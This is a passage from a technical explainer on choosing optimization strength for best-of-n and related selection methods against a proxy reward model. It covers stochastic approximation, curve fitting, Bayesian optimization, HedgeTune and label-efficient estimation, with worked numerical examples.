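A team might want to tune n together with the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the candidate answers are, and the weight of a second reward model. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz method would need a separate comparison for each setting before every step. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall introduced in 1992, needs only one comparison per step, however many settings there are.

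At each step the team flips a coin for every setting k, which gives Δₖ = +1 or −1. It then compares the system with all settings shifted by +cΔₖ against the system with all settings shifted by −cΔₖ, and updates each setting by

aₙ × (label)/(2cΔₖ).

Suppose the coin flips give the first system a higher n and a lower temperature, and the labeller prefers that system. The team then raises n and lowers the temperature, although only one of the two changes may have helped. On other steps the coin flips pair a higher n with a higher temperature, so the effect of temperature on the update for n averages out.

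Dippon and Renz note that if quality is a quadratic function of k settings, comparing each setting separately takes k times as many measurements as SPSA to reach the same accuracy at the same spacing. For other functions, either method can be more accurate, depending on the third derivatives.

The gain is harder to choose with several settings, because it has to be large enough for the setting that affects quality least, and this makes the other settings noisier than necessary. Cicek, Broadie and Zeevi extend their automatic adjustments to this case in *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*. They report significant improvements on test functions and on a problem of choosing stock levels for several products.

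## Fitting the whole curve: regression and Bayesian optimization

Bisection and stochastic approximation use each label to decide which way to move. A team can instead fit a curve to all its labels and choose the setting where that curve is highest. Labels at one setting then help estimate quality at every other setting, but only if the team assumes something about the curve's shape. The strongest common assumption is that the curve is a parabola. Bayesian optimization usually assumes only that nearby settings have similar quality.

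### Fitting a parabola

Suppose the team compares optimized answers with the original model's and assumes a preference rate of 0.50 + ad − bd². It knows the rate at d = 0 without any labels, so it needs only two more settings. It chooses the middle and the top of the range, d = 1.2 and d = 2.4. Let y₁ and y₂ be the measured rates at these settings, minus 0.50. Solving the two equations gives

b = y₁/1.44 − y₂/2.88,

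peak = a/(2b) = 0.6(4y₁ − y₂)/(2y₁ − y₂).

The true values in the invented example, 0.120 and 0.096, put the peak at 1.6, as they should. To first order, an error of one percentage point in y₁ moves the estimated peak by 0.056, and the same error in y₂ moves it by 0.069. With m labels per setting, the variance of the estimated peak is therefore about

(5.56² × 0.236 + 6.94² × 0.241)/m = 18.9/m.

Keeping the shortfall under one point with 95% confidence requires 1.96 standard deviations to be at most 0.447. That takes 363 labels per setting, or about 725 in all.

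This figure is too low because the first-order calculation assumes that chance hardly affects the curvature b. With 363 labels per setting, the standard error of b is 0.020, which is 40% of its true value. When chance makes the fitted curve too flat, the estimated peak moves far to the right. The estimate is more than 0.447 too high exactly when the fitted slope at d = 2.047 is positive. With 725 labels in all, this happens 13% of the time, and the estimate is almost never too low. Reducing the risk to 5% takes about 770 labels per setting, or 1,540 in all.

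That is still about a seventh of what the six-setting plan needs, and the result depends less on where the peak lies. If the peak were at 1.4, the same 1,540 labels would miss the one-point target only 2% of the time.

### When the curve is not a parabola

A team could also fit the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d). The table shows where the fitted peak would lie if the team had unlimited labels but chose the wrong formula. The logarithmic curve has the same peak as the parabola, and the lopsided curve falls away from its peak four times as steeply above it as below it.

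| True curve | Fitted curve | Labelled settings | Fitted peak | Shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | Logarithmic | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.40 | 0.2 |
| Logarithmic | Parabola | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.71 | 0.03 |
| Lopsided | Parabola | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| Logarithmic | Parabola | 0.6 and 1.2 | 1.16 | 0.5 |
| Parabola | Logarithmic | 0.6 and 1.2 | 4.4, so the team picks 2.4 | 3.2 |

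The choice between the two formulas matters little when the labelled settings lie on both sides of the peak, but a great deal when the team has to extrapolate.

Labels at a third setting could reveal that the formula is wrong, but this check takes more labels than the search. For the lopsided curve, the fitted parabola predicts a preference rate of 59% at d = 1.8, where the true rate is 62%. The team would need about 3,500 labels at each of the three settings to detect this error with 80% power. A team that fits a formula with only a couple of thousand labels therefore mostly has to assume that the formula is right.

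### A prior over curves

Bayesian optimization does not need a fixed formula for the curve. The team starts with a probability distribution over possible curves, updates it after each batch of labels, and uses the result to choose the next setting to test. Harold Kushner published an early version in 1964 for noisy curves with many peaks.

The usual starting point is a Gaussian process, which treats the values of the curve at any finite set of settings as jointly normal. A kernel function gives the covariance between the values at two settings. A common choice is

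k(d, d′) = s² exp(−(d − d′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here s is the typical distance of the curve from its prior mean, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between the curve's values at two settings falls as the settings get farther apart. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.92 for settings 0.4 apart and 0.49 for settings 1.2 apart.

Let y be the list of measured preference rates, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings, and k(d) the list of kernel values between d and those settings. N is a diagonal matrix of noise variances, p(1 − p)/m for a batch of m labels. With a prior mean of μ₀, the updated mean and variance at any setting are

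μ(d) = μ₀ + k(d)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − μ₀),

σ²(d) = k(d, d) − k(d)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k(d).

The update for a single new batch at setting x is simpler. If c(d, x) is the current covariance between the values at d and x, and τ² is the noise variance of the batch, the mean at d rises by

c(d, x)/(c(x, x) + τ²) × (result − μ(x)),

and the variance at d falls by c(d, x)²/(c(x, x) + τ²).

Suppose the team in the invented example sets the prior mean to 50%, s to 10 percentage points and ℓ to 1, and includes the known value at d = 0. It then collects 600 labels at d = 1.2, and 62.0% favour the optimized answer. The standard error is two points, so τ² = 4. The variance at d = 1.2 was 76 before these labels, so the new result gets a weight of 76/(76 + 4) = 0.95, and the mean at d = 1.2 becomes 50 + 0.95 × 12 = 61.4%.

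A second batch of 600 labels, at d = 2.4, gives 59.6%, which is 2.7 points above the model's prediction. The variance at 2.4 was 73 and its covariance with the value at 1.6 was 26, so the estimate at 1.6 rises by 26/77 × 2.7 = 0.9 points, although nobody has labelled an answer from that setting.

| d | Estimate after the batch at 1.2 | Estimate after the batch at 2.4 | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
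| 0.6 | 56.4% ± 2.7 | 56.1% ± 2.5 | 57.8% |
| 1.2 | 61.4% ± 1.9 | 61.5% ± 1.9 | 62.0% |
| 1.6 | 61.8% ± 3.9 | 62.7% ± 2.5 | 62.8% |
| 2.0 | 59.9% ± 6.6 | 61.8% ± 2.6 | 62.0% |
| 2.4 | 56.9% ± 8.6 | 59.5% ± 1.9 | 59.6% |

The ranges are one standard deviation. The estimate is now highest at about 1.6. Both batches happened to match the true rates exactly, which makes the method look more accurate than it usually would. With normal random variation in the batches, the team would miss the one-point target about 3% of the time with these 1,200 labels and about 5% of the time with 950. The parabola needed 1,540 labels for the same 5% risk. This method needs fewer only because of its prior, which happens to suit this curve.

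### Choosing the next setting

After each batch, the team scores every candidate setting with an acquisition rule and tests the one that scores highest. Three rules are common.

The upper confidence bound is μ(d) + κσ(d), where a larger κ favours settings the team is less certain about. After the first batch in the example, with κ = 2, the bound is highest, at 74%, at the upper end of the range, so the team would test d = 2.4 next.

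Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best value so far, f⁺, counting zero if it falls short:

EI(d) = (μ(d) − f⁺)Φ(z) + σ(d)φ(z), with z = (μ(d) − f⁺)/σ(d),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With f⁺ = 61.4%, it is highest at about d = 1.9, so this rule would choose a less extreme setting.

The knowledge gradient is the amount by which the next batch should raise the highest estimated value on the whole curve:

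KG(x) = E[max μ_new(d) after a batch at x] − max μ(d).

It suits a team that only wants a good final choice, because it can direct labelling to a setting the team would never use, as long as labels there would improve the choice among the other settings.

Expected improvement depends on f⁺, which the team doesn't know when measurements are noisy. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that substituting the model's own estimate can make the search cluster its tests and explore too little. Their remedy, noisy expected improvement, draws many plausible sets of true values for the tested settings, calculates ordinary expected improvement for each set, and averages the results. It never proposes the same setting twice, so it is unsuitable for choosing among a few saved checkpoints, but on a continuous scale it can gather more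 evidence by testing nearby settings.

Letham and colleagues used the method in experiments at Facebook, where measurement error was about as large as the effects of interest. To tune six parameters of a ranking system, they tested 31 evenly spread configurations and then three that the method proposed. One of the three met a quality constraint and beat both the existing system and everything in the first batch. In a second experiment, they tuned seven compiler settings to reduce server load. They ran 30 initial tests and then 70 that the method proposed, and the best configuration was the 83rd they tested.

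They also ran simulations on four test problems, each with ten batches of five tests. Noisy expected improvement found better solutions with fewer tests than the version that substitutes an estimate for f⁺. The two methods are identical without noise, so the whole difference came from how they handle noise.

Later tests also suggest that the choice of rule for picking tests matters more as noise grows. *Choosing a Suitable Acquisition Function for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found that, on a standard test function, an upper-confidence rule that picks batch members one by one did clearly worse than rules based on random simulation when noise reached 20%. *Bayesian Optimization for Intrinsically Noisy Response Surfaces* (2025) concludes that the usual rules place too many tests near the best setting so far and explore too little.

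The first batch is especially important when a team can run only two rounds of labelling. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) tested this case with two batches of 24 noisy measurements. Its method for planning the first batch came first or second on every test function, while random and evenly spread starts did noticeably worse. Those problems had at least four parameters. An evenly spread first batch leaves much smaller gaps when there is only one parameter.

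### Limits for smooth and rough curves

*Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* (Scarlett, 2018) examines how well any search over a single setting can do. Scarlett assumed that the curve comes from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and that each measurement has normal noise with standard deviation σ. With high probability, the curve has one highest peak clearly above any others, its first two derivatives are bounded, and it resembles a parabola near the peak.

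Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls of all T tested settings. Scarlett proved that the best possible cumulative regret grows at least as fast as σ√T and no faster than σ√(T log T), up to constant factors. The average shortfall per test therefore falls roughly as 1/√T, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many labels.

The lower bound comes from a case where the curve's exact shape is known, but not whether it is shifted left or right by a small distance Δ. In the invented example, the two shifted curves differ by 0.2xΔ at a distance x from the midpoint between their peaks. To keep its shortfalls small, the search has to stay within about Δ of that midpoint, where the curves differ by at most about 0.2Δ². But T measurements can't reveal a difference much smaller than σ/√T. If Δ² is of that order, the measurements can't distinguish the curves, and the search has a shortfall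 proportional to Δ² on each test, which adds up to a total proportional to σ√T.

A team that pays labellers can test poor settings without showing the answers to users, so it can collect its labels at x = 1, where the curves differ by 0.2Δ. With T labels there, it can detect a shift of order 1/√T, and the final shortfall is of order 1/T. The lower bound on cumulative regret therefore doesn't limit how small the shortfall of the team's final setting can be. The upper bound is still informative, because a team that picked one of its tested settings at random would have an expected shortfall of at most order σ√(log T/T). Scarlett designed the algorithm behind the upper bound for the proof and doesn't expect it to perform well in practice.

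*Tight Regret Bounds for Noisy Optimization of a Brownian Motion* (Wang, Tan and Scarlett, 2020) bounds the final shortfall itself for a continuous curve so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. It proves that the smallest possible expected shortfall after T measurements lies between orders 1/√(T log T) and log T/√T. The paper's algorithm repeatedly halves the intervals that might contain the peak and discards the rest. With each halving, it doubles the number of measurements per point, because the variance of the curve within an interval also halves.

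Most of these tests are needed because the measurements are noisy. Wang and colleagues cite a method for noiseless measurements that comes within ε of the maximum after a number of tests that grows only as log²(1/ε).

Expected quality under best-of-n is a smooth function of n, so the rough case is too pessimistic for it. The rough case may fit training runs better, since quality can jump between checkpoints.

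### Priors with a single peak

An ordinary Gaussian process can produce curves with several peaks even when the team knows the true curve has only one. If ℓ is 0.5 instead of 1 in the invented example, the same two batches give an estimated curve with a peak near 1.3 and a second, smaller one near 2.2. Park, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* that a prior flexible enough to approximate every continuous curve can't realistically guarantee a single peak.

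One solution is to constrain the slope. The slope of a smooth Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so a team can discard curves whose slope changes from negative back to positive. Jauch and Peña (2016), in *Bayesian optimization with shape constraints*, imposed this condition at the tested settings and 100 other points while tuning two parameters of a model that predicts ozone levels. The constrained search settled on a solution sooner and with less uncertainty than the unconstrained one, although they compared the searches from only one starting point.

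*Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find an office worker's favourite temperature, a problem much like tuning optimization strength. The method asks the worker whether they would prefer a warmer or cooler room. Its model includes a second curve that can only decrease. At 17 temperatures between 20 and 28°C, the model forces the slope of the worker's satisfaction to have the same sign as this curve, so satisfaction can change from rising to falling only once.

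The constraint also stopped the search from wasting questions at the ends of the range. If a worker wants a warmer room at 21°C, the model infers the same answer at 20°C. In simulations, the search found the best temperature to the nearest half degree after five or six questions, fewer than with random questions.

AI teams can't expect such small numbers, because every answer was correct in the simulated sessions that Awalgaonkar and colleagues list. In the invented example, even the widest comparison needs about 165 labels to give the correct answer 95% of the time, so five such answers would need more than 800 labels.

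Park and colleagues instead build single-peaked curves by starting with a simple hill and randomly stretching and bending the space around it. They train a neural network on many such curves to guess where the peak is. The search then uses Thompson sampling, which tests each setting with the probability that it is the best one. With eight parameters, the single-peak prior tended to beat their other priors, although none of the standard test functions had a single peak. With 16 or 25 parameters, priors that allowed extra bumps did better, and on some problems ordinary Gaussian processes beat all of their priors. The training data contained no measurement noise, so these results are weak evidence about searches with human labels.

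### Learning from pairwise choices

Head-to-head labels don't measure either setting's quality directly. Preferential Bayesian optimization therefore puts the Gaussian process on a hidden quality scale. As *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) sets out the model, each of the two options gets its hidden quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the person chooses the higher total. The difference between the two noise terms has variance 2σ², so

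P(A beats B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B))/(√2σ)).

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses this formula to choose which pairs to show people. In the invented example, people prefer d = 2.0 to d = 0.4 in 56.4% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.23σ on the hidden scale.

The labels depend only on differences in the curve's value between settings. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the value itself therefore stays high even at settings that people have compared, and that the usual acquisition rules need adjusting. Single choices also make the updated distribution non-normal, which complicates the calculations. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, nevertheless derived an exact formula for the knowledge gradient. This rule often beat existing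 ones on test problems, though they also present a case in which it does poorly.

A team can avoid most of this difficulty by collecting hundreds of labels per pair. Each pair's win rate minus 50% is then an approximately normal measurement of f(A) − f(B), so the ordinary formulas apply with differences in place of values.

Theoretical guarantees for pairwise searches vary widely. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) compares earlier bounds on cumulative regret, the total shortfall after T labels. Ignoring factors that depend on the kernel, one bound grows as T^(3/4) and another as √T, so cutting the average shortfall to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many labels under the first and 100 times as many under the second.

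### A wrong length scale, misjudged noise and false confidence

The length scale determines how far the team can generalize from a label. With ℓ = 1, knowing the value at d = 1.2 exactly would explain 85% of the prior variance at d = 1.6, ignoring the known value at d = 0. With ℓ = 0.2, it would explain only 2%, and the team would have to test many more settings. A length scale that is too long is more dangerous than one that is too short, because the model may rule out a peak between two tested settings.

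Most software picks the length scale that makes the results so far most likely. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) gives an example where this fails. The curve has a narrow peak at 0.3, but a fit to five points suggests a smooth curve that is highest at 1, so the search keeps testing 1 and never finds the peak. Simply shortening the length scale weakens the guarantee on performance, since halving it in a one-dimensional search roughly doubles the leading term of the bound on cumulative regret. The paper's method instead runs several length scales side by side and drops those that perform worse than their guarantees allow. It beat the usual fitting method on a mix of synthetic and real problems.

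Noise is easier to handle with preference labels than with most measurements. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, warn that fitting to few data points can settle on a poor solution, which especially affects the noise estimate. A team with independent labels doesn't need to estimate the noise this way, because it can calculate the noise variance as p(1 − p)/m.

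That formula fails if the labels are not independent. With three labels per pair of answers and 72% agreement, the variance is 1.88 times as large, so the standard error of 600 labels is 2.7 points instead of 2.0. A model that assumes 2.0 gives too much weight to chance results. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) describes a method that can correct for this by raising the likelihood of the data to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight. For normal noise, a power of 0.53 would treat the 600 labels as about 320 independent ones, which is the correct number here.

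Even when the noise is modeled correctly, the reported uncertainty depends on parameters that a short search can't determine, such as the length scale ℓ. With the same 1,200 labels in the invented example, the standard deviation at d = 1.6 is 6.6 points if ℓ = 0.5, 2.5 points if ℓ = 1, and 1.6 points if ℓ = 2. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) concludes that ranges based on fitted parameters are not generally reliable without further correction. A team can instead average over many plausible parameter values. According to *ORTHOBO* (2026), this reduces overconfidence but adds random error to the acquisition scores. With only two or three tested settings, the average depends mostly on the team's prior beliefs about ℓ, so curves from earlier systems may be a better guide to ℓ than the new labels.

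## Reusing one set of labels for every best-of-n setting

The search methods described so far require new human judgments for each optimization strength. Much of that work is unnecessary for best-of-n. Best-of-10 and best-of-34 return answers from the same original model and differ only in how often they return an answer of a given proxy rank. A team that knows how good the answers are at each rank can therefore calculate true quality at every n.

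### From ranks to a whole curve

Let Q(u) again be the average true quality of answers at proxy rank u. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so average quality at n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

Q does not depend on n. Once a team has estimated it from labels, changing n only changes the weights.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a version for a finite pool. Suppose a team has labelled K answers to one prompt and sorted them by proxy reward, lowest first. To estimate quality at n, the team can average the winner's quality over every possible subset of n answers, which is more precise than repeatedly drawing n answers at random. Answer j wins when the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 answers below it, so its weight in the average is C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

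Here is the calculation for five answers, of which only the third and fourth are good.

| Position by proxy reward | Quality | Weight at n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 (highest) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
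| Estimated quality | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Five labels give an estimate for every n up to 5, and the estimates are highest at n = 2. Each estimate is unbiased but very noisy, so a team would average over many prompts. The team should rank each answer only against other answers to the same prompt, because a reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts.

The team can label one answer per prompt instead of a whole pool if it also scores enough unlabelled answers to find out where the labelled one ranks. With preference labels, the labeller compares that answer with a fresh one from the original model.

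### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues use the same identity in HedgeTune, an algorithm that calculates the hacking threshold directly. Its inputs are a selection method and a list of answers, each with a proxy reward and a true score.

1. It replaces each proxy reward with a rank between 0 and 1.
2. For a trial setting, it multiplies each true score by the rate at which that answer's weight changes as the setting increases, and adds up the results.
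3. It adjusts the setting until the sum is zero, using a standard root-finding method such as bisection. For best-of-n, it rounds the result to a whole number.

The weight n·u^(n−1) changes with n at the rate (1 + n log u)·u^(n−1), so the threshold solves

∫ Q(u)(1 + n log u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

The bracket is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive for ranks above it. At n = 34 the sign changes at rank 0.971, so a small increase in n moves weight from answers below the 97th percentile to answers above it. At the threshold, this shift does not change average quality.

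Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with a true quality proportional to u^12(1 − u), which is highest at the 92nd percentile. V(n) is then proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which is largest at n = √156 ≈ 12.5. Average quality, as a share of the best possible answer's quality, is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, and 0.27 at n = 100.

A solution to the equation can also be a local minimum of V(n). In the earlier counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, the equation has one solution near 45, which is a peak, and another near 4,650, which is the lowest point between two peaks. A team can avoid choosing a minimum by calculating V(n) for every n and picking the n with the highest value, which requires no more labels than solving the equation.

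### Best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n

The same labels serve any method that selects answers by rank, because only the weights differ.

Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. The winner ranks below u if the one compulsory draw does, which has probability u, and all the additional draws do too, which has probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Differentiating the product gives the density

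(1 + μu)e^(−μ(1−u)).

The threshold is the μ at which Q(u)·[u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)] averages zero under this density.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced best-of-Poisson because it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. If the proxy reward is the answer's rank, u, the optimal method multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λu). Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average reward with at most 0.007 more KL divergence. This close match doesn't extend to raw rewards, which may have long tails that converting to ranks removes.

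Soft best-of-n draws a pool with a fixed number of candidates and uses λ to control how strongly it favours high ranks. Let pᵢ be the probability that it selects candidate i, and let uᵢ be that candidate's rank. As λ increases, pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average rank of the selected candidate. The expected quality of the selected candidate therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and rank in the pool, with each candidate weighted by pᵢ. This covariance averages zero over many pools at the best λ, unless that λ is at an end of its range.

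In the main text of their paper, Khalaf and colleagues give a different condition, that the overall covariance between quality and rank is zero. This can't be right in general, because with n = 1 there is nothing to select and λ has no effect, but quality and rank can still be correlated. They derive the correct condition in the appendix.

Soft best-of-n has no simple density, so HedgeTune has to simulate pools of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues warn that simple estimates can be numerically unstable here and that their theorem doesn't cover this method. Soft best-of-n can still help when n is already too large, because a lower λ can recover some of the lost quality. If n is too small, no λ reaches the peak.

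### Experiments with millions of gold scores

Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods in two experiments, both with far more true scores than a team could buy from people. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores for them served as true quality. The researchers then made the proxy misleading by reversing the order of the best 5 to 20% of summaries. Even with only 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

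In the second experiment, the proxies were small reward models trained on comparisons. The researchers tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, which required about 10 million gold scores, again from a reward model. When true quality rose and then fell, soft best-of-n reached the same peak as the other two methods and then stayed nearly level as n increased. With some proxies, any selection reduced quality, so the best choice was n = 1 or λ = 0. With others, quality fell or stayed flat at first and rose suddenly at large n.

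Ten million human labels would cost about $3 million at the 30 cents per label that Dubois and colleagues paid. The experiments therefore show that the calculation works when true scores are plentiful, but they don't show how few true scores are enough.

### Which answers to label

The simplest plan is to label random answers from the original model, so that their ranks are uniform, but this wastes most of the labels. At n = 64, nearly half of winners come from the top 1% of ranks, where only one label in a hundred falls.

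To calculate the loss, count each label as +½ if the chosen answer wins and −½ if it loses. The estimate of V(n) is 0.50 plus the average of these values multiplied by their weights. Each value has a square of ¼, so the variance per label is close to ¼ times the average squared weight. A label on an actual best-of-n answer has a variance of about ¼. With uniform ranks, the average squared weight is

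∫ n²u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1),

so a label is worth (2n − 1)/n² of a direct one. That is 5.8% at n = 34 and 3.1% at n = 64.

A team can do much better by choosing which ranks to label. If it draws ranks with density g(u), each label's weight becomes n·u^(n−1)/g(u), because an answer that is more likely to receive a label has to count for less. A good choice is a density proportional to 1/(1 − u), cut off at the top 0.01%. The area under 1/(1 − u) up to that point is log 10,000 = 9.21, so the average squared weight is

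9.21 ∫ n²u^(2n−2)(1 − u) du = 9.21n/(4n − 2).

At n = 64 this is 2.32, so a label is worth 43% of a direct one. The value is almost the same for any n from 10 to several hundred. This density puts a quarter of the labels in the bottom 90% of ranks and a quarter in each of the next 9%, 0.9% and 0.09%, so many labels always fall in the part of the ranking that matters for a particular n.

| Rank of the labelled answer | Weight at n = 4, uniform ranks | Weight at n = 4, density 1/(1 − u) | Weight at n = 64, uniform ranks | Weight at n = 64, density 1/(1 − u) |
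|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 34 | 3.1 |
| 0.999 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.6 |

With uniform ranks, the estimate at n = 64 depends on a few labels with very large weights. The second density keeps every label's weight at or below 3.4 at that n.

The cut-off leaves out 0.6% of the winners at n = 64 but 8% at n = 860. A team can include them by extending the density at a constant level over the top 0.01%, which lowers the value of a label to about 39%. In practice, the team could draw 10,000 answers to a prompt, score them all, and pick one to label, choosing the t-th highest-scoring answer with probability proportional to 1/t.

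In the invented example, suppose the team uses this procedure to choose among the same six settings as before, from n = 2 to n = 860. The hardest error to avoid is preferring n = 860 to n = 34, when the true gap is 3.2 points. The same labels estimate both settings, so what matters is the difference between each label's two weights. Its average square is about 4.44. Keeping the risk of this error at 2.5% takes

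1.96² × (4.44/4)/0.032² ≈ 4,200 labels in all,

compared with 11,000 when the team labels each setting separately. With uniform ranks the average square is 382, and the total would be about 360,000. Bisection needed fewer than 4,200 labels, but it assumed a symmetric curve with one peak, whereas this calculation holds for any Q.

This method needs fewer labels but more computation. With 2,000 answers per prompt instead of 10,000, the team would need about 4,500 labels and 9 million answers, while the six-setting plan needs 1.9 million answers. At 30 cents a label, the team saves about $1,950 on labels, so the method saves money overall only if an extra answer costs less than about 0.03 cents to generate and score. The team could collect several labels from each pool, but labels on the same prompt are partly redundant.

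If the team replaces its reward model, it can keep the labels. It rescores the pools, finds each labelled answer's new rank u, and weights its label by n·u^(n−1) divided by the probability density with which it originally chose that answer. But if the team replaces the model that writes the answers, the labels describe answers that the new model may not write.

### Using labels from earlier records

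A company may already have user feedback on answers its system gave without selecting among candidates. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate best-of-n quality from such feedback, using only one rated answer per prompt. They criticize HedgeTune for requiring true scores for every candidate and giving no measure of uncertainty.

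Their method adds a model that predicts true quality. For each prompt it draws one pool of unrated answers and uses that pool for every n. The estimate is

(average predicted quality of best-of-n winners) + (average of weight × (rating − prediction)).

Assuming no ties, a rated answer that scores above L of the M answers in the pool gets weight n·C(L, n − 1)/C(M, n − 1). This weight averages exactly n·u^(n−1), even though the pool is finite. As in prediction-powered inference, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

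The rated answers still have uniform ranks, and good predictions only partly make up for that. With 72% agreement between labellers, predictions can explain at most 44% of a label's variance. At n = 64, explaining that much would raise a label's value from 3.1% to about 5.5% of a direct label's.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two ways to choose n. The first takes the n with the highest estimated quality. The second calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate's improvement over n = 1. It chooses the n with the highest bound, or stays at n = 1 if no bound is positive. The bounds hold for all candidates at once, so they remain valid when the team uses the same data to choose n. With enough data, this second rule is very unlikely to leave a system worse than the original model. Their tests with grade-school mathematics problems showed the need for such a rule. For three language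 models, with 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 questions, accuracy peaked and then fell as n grew, while the average proxy reward kept rising.

Scores used to pick the winner can't also measure its quality. If two answers are equally good and a judge scores each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, the higher score overstates the winner's quality by 0.56σ on average. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study a system that picks its winner using J scores per candidate. They prove that a fixed set of K scores per candidate allows an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected score only if J is less than K. When J = K, one new score for the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible. Similarly, a team shouldn't estimate Q from labels it used to train the reward model, because the model may have learned the noise in those labels.

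### An audit of the top of the ranking

A team that already uses a fixed n may only want to know whether that n is too high. Gui and colleagues designed an audit for this and applied it, with 32 answers per prompt, to the same 65 combinations of task and reward model they had checked for declines.

For each combination, they split the prompts into two halves. On one half, they compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring answers with the average of all 32. If the top four were worse, they capped n at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the best results on that half. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then measured the effect on the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated the procedure.

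The top four answers were worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations, all on programming problems. In those six, the cap raised correctness on the other half by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for four reward models after correction for multiple tests. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points. Soft best-of-n, with λ chosen on the first half, did about as well, with average gains of 9.2 points in the six combinations and 0.68 points over all 65.

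The audit predicted very well where a cap would help, but so did ordinary ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. The difference between them was not statistically clear. The audit's advantage is that it also indicates which values of n are affected. The wrong programs at the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to contain valid code and documentation. People judging these programs by appearance might have made the same mistakes as the reward models, although the automated correctness checks did not.

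For the first check, a human labeller could compare a random answer from the top four of 32 with a fresh answer from the original model. If people preferred the top-four answer 45% of the time, only about 270 labels would be needed for a 95% chance that the majority went against it.

But the audit detects a problem only when the top-ranked answers are worse than average. In the invented example, people still prefer best-of-860 answers to the original model's answers 59.6% of the time. With pools of 860 answers, the top eighth would look better than average, so the team would leave n at 860 and lose 3.2 points. A team that wants the best n has to estimate the whole curve.

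### Tuning several weights from one pool

A labelled pool can also help a team choose how to combine several scores. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, developed a version of soft best-of-n that does this. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. It selects a candidate with probability proportional to

exp(ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … − s₁),

where each s is a score from one model and each ω is its weight. The first score is the candidate's log probability under the model that wrote it. SLOP subtracts it once because likely answers already appear more often among the candidates. To set the weights, the researchers calculate the average true quality of the selected answers in a labelled pool and adjust the weights to increase it.

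Their first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with pictures, 200 for calibration and 4,041 for testing. They combined a vision-language model with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could vary. HedgeTune is essentially the special case in which ω₁ is 1 and the proxy's weight can't be negative. This restricted version gave the proxy no weight when it was right 40% of the time or less, roughly the rate of random guessing. The unrestricted version gave an unreliable proxy a negative weight, because a proxy that usually favours wrong answers helps to rule them out.

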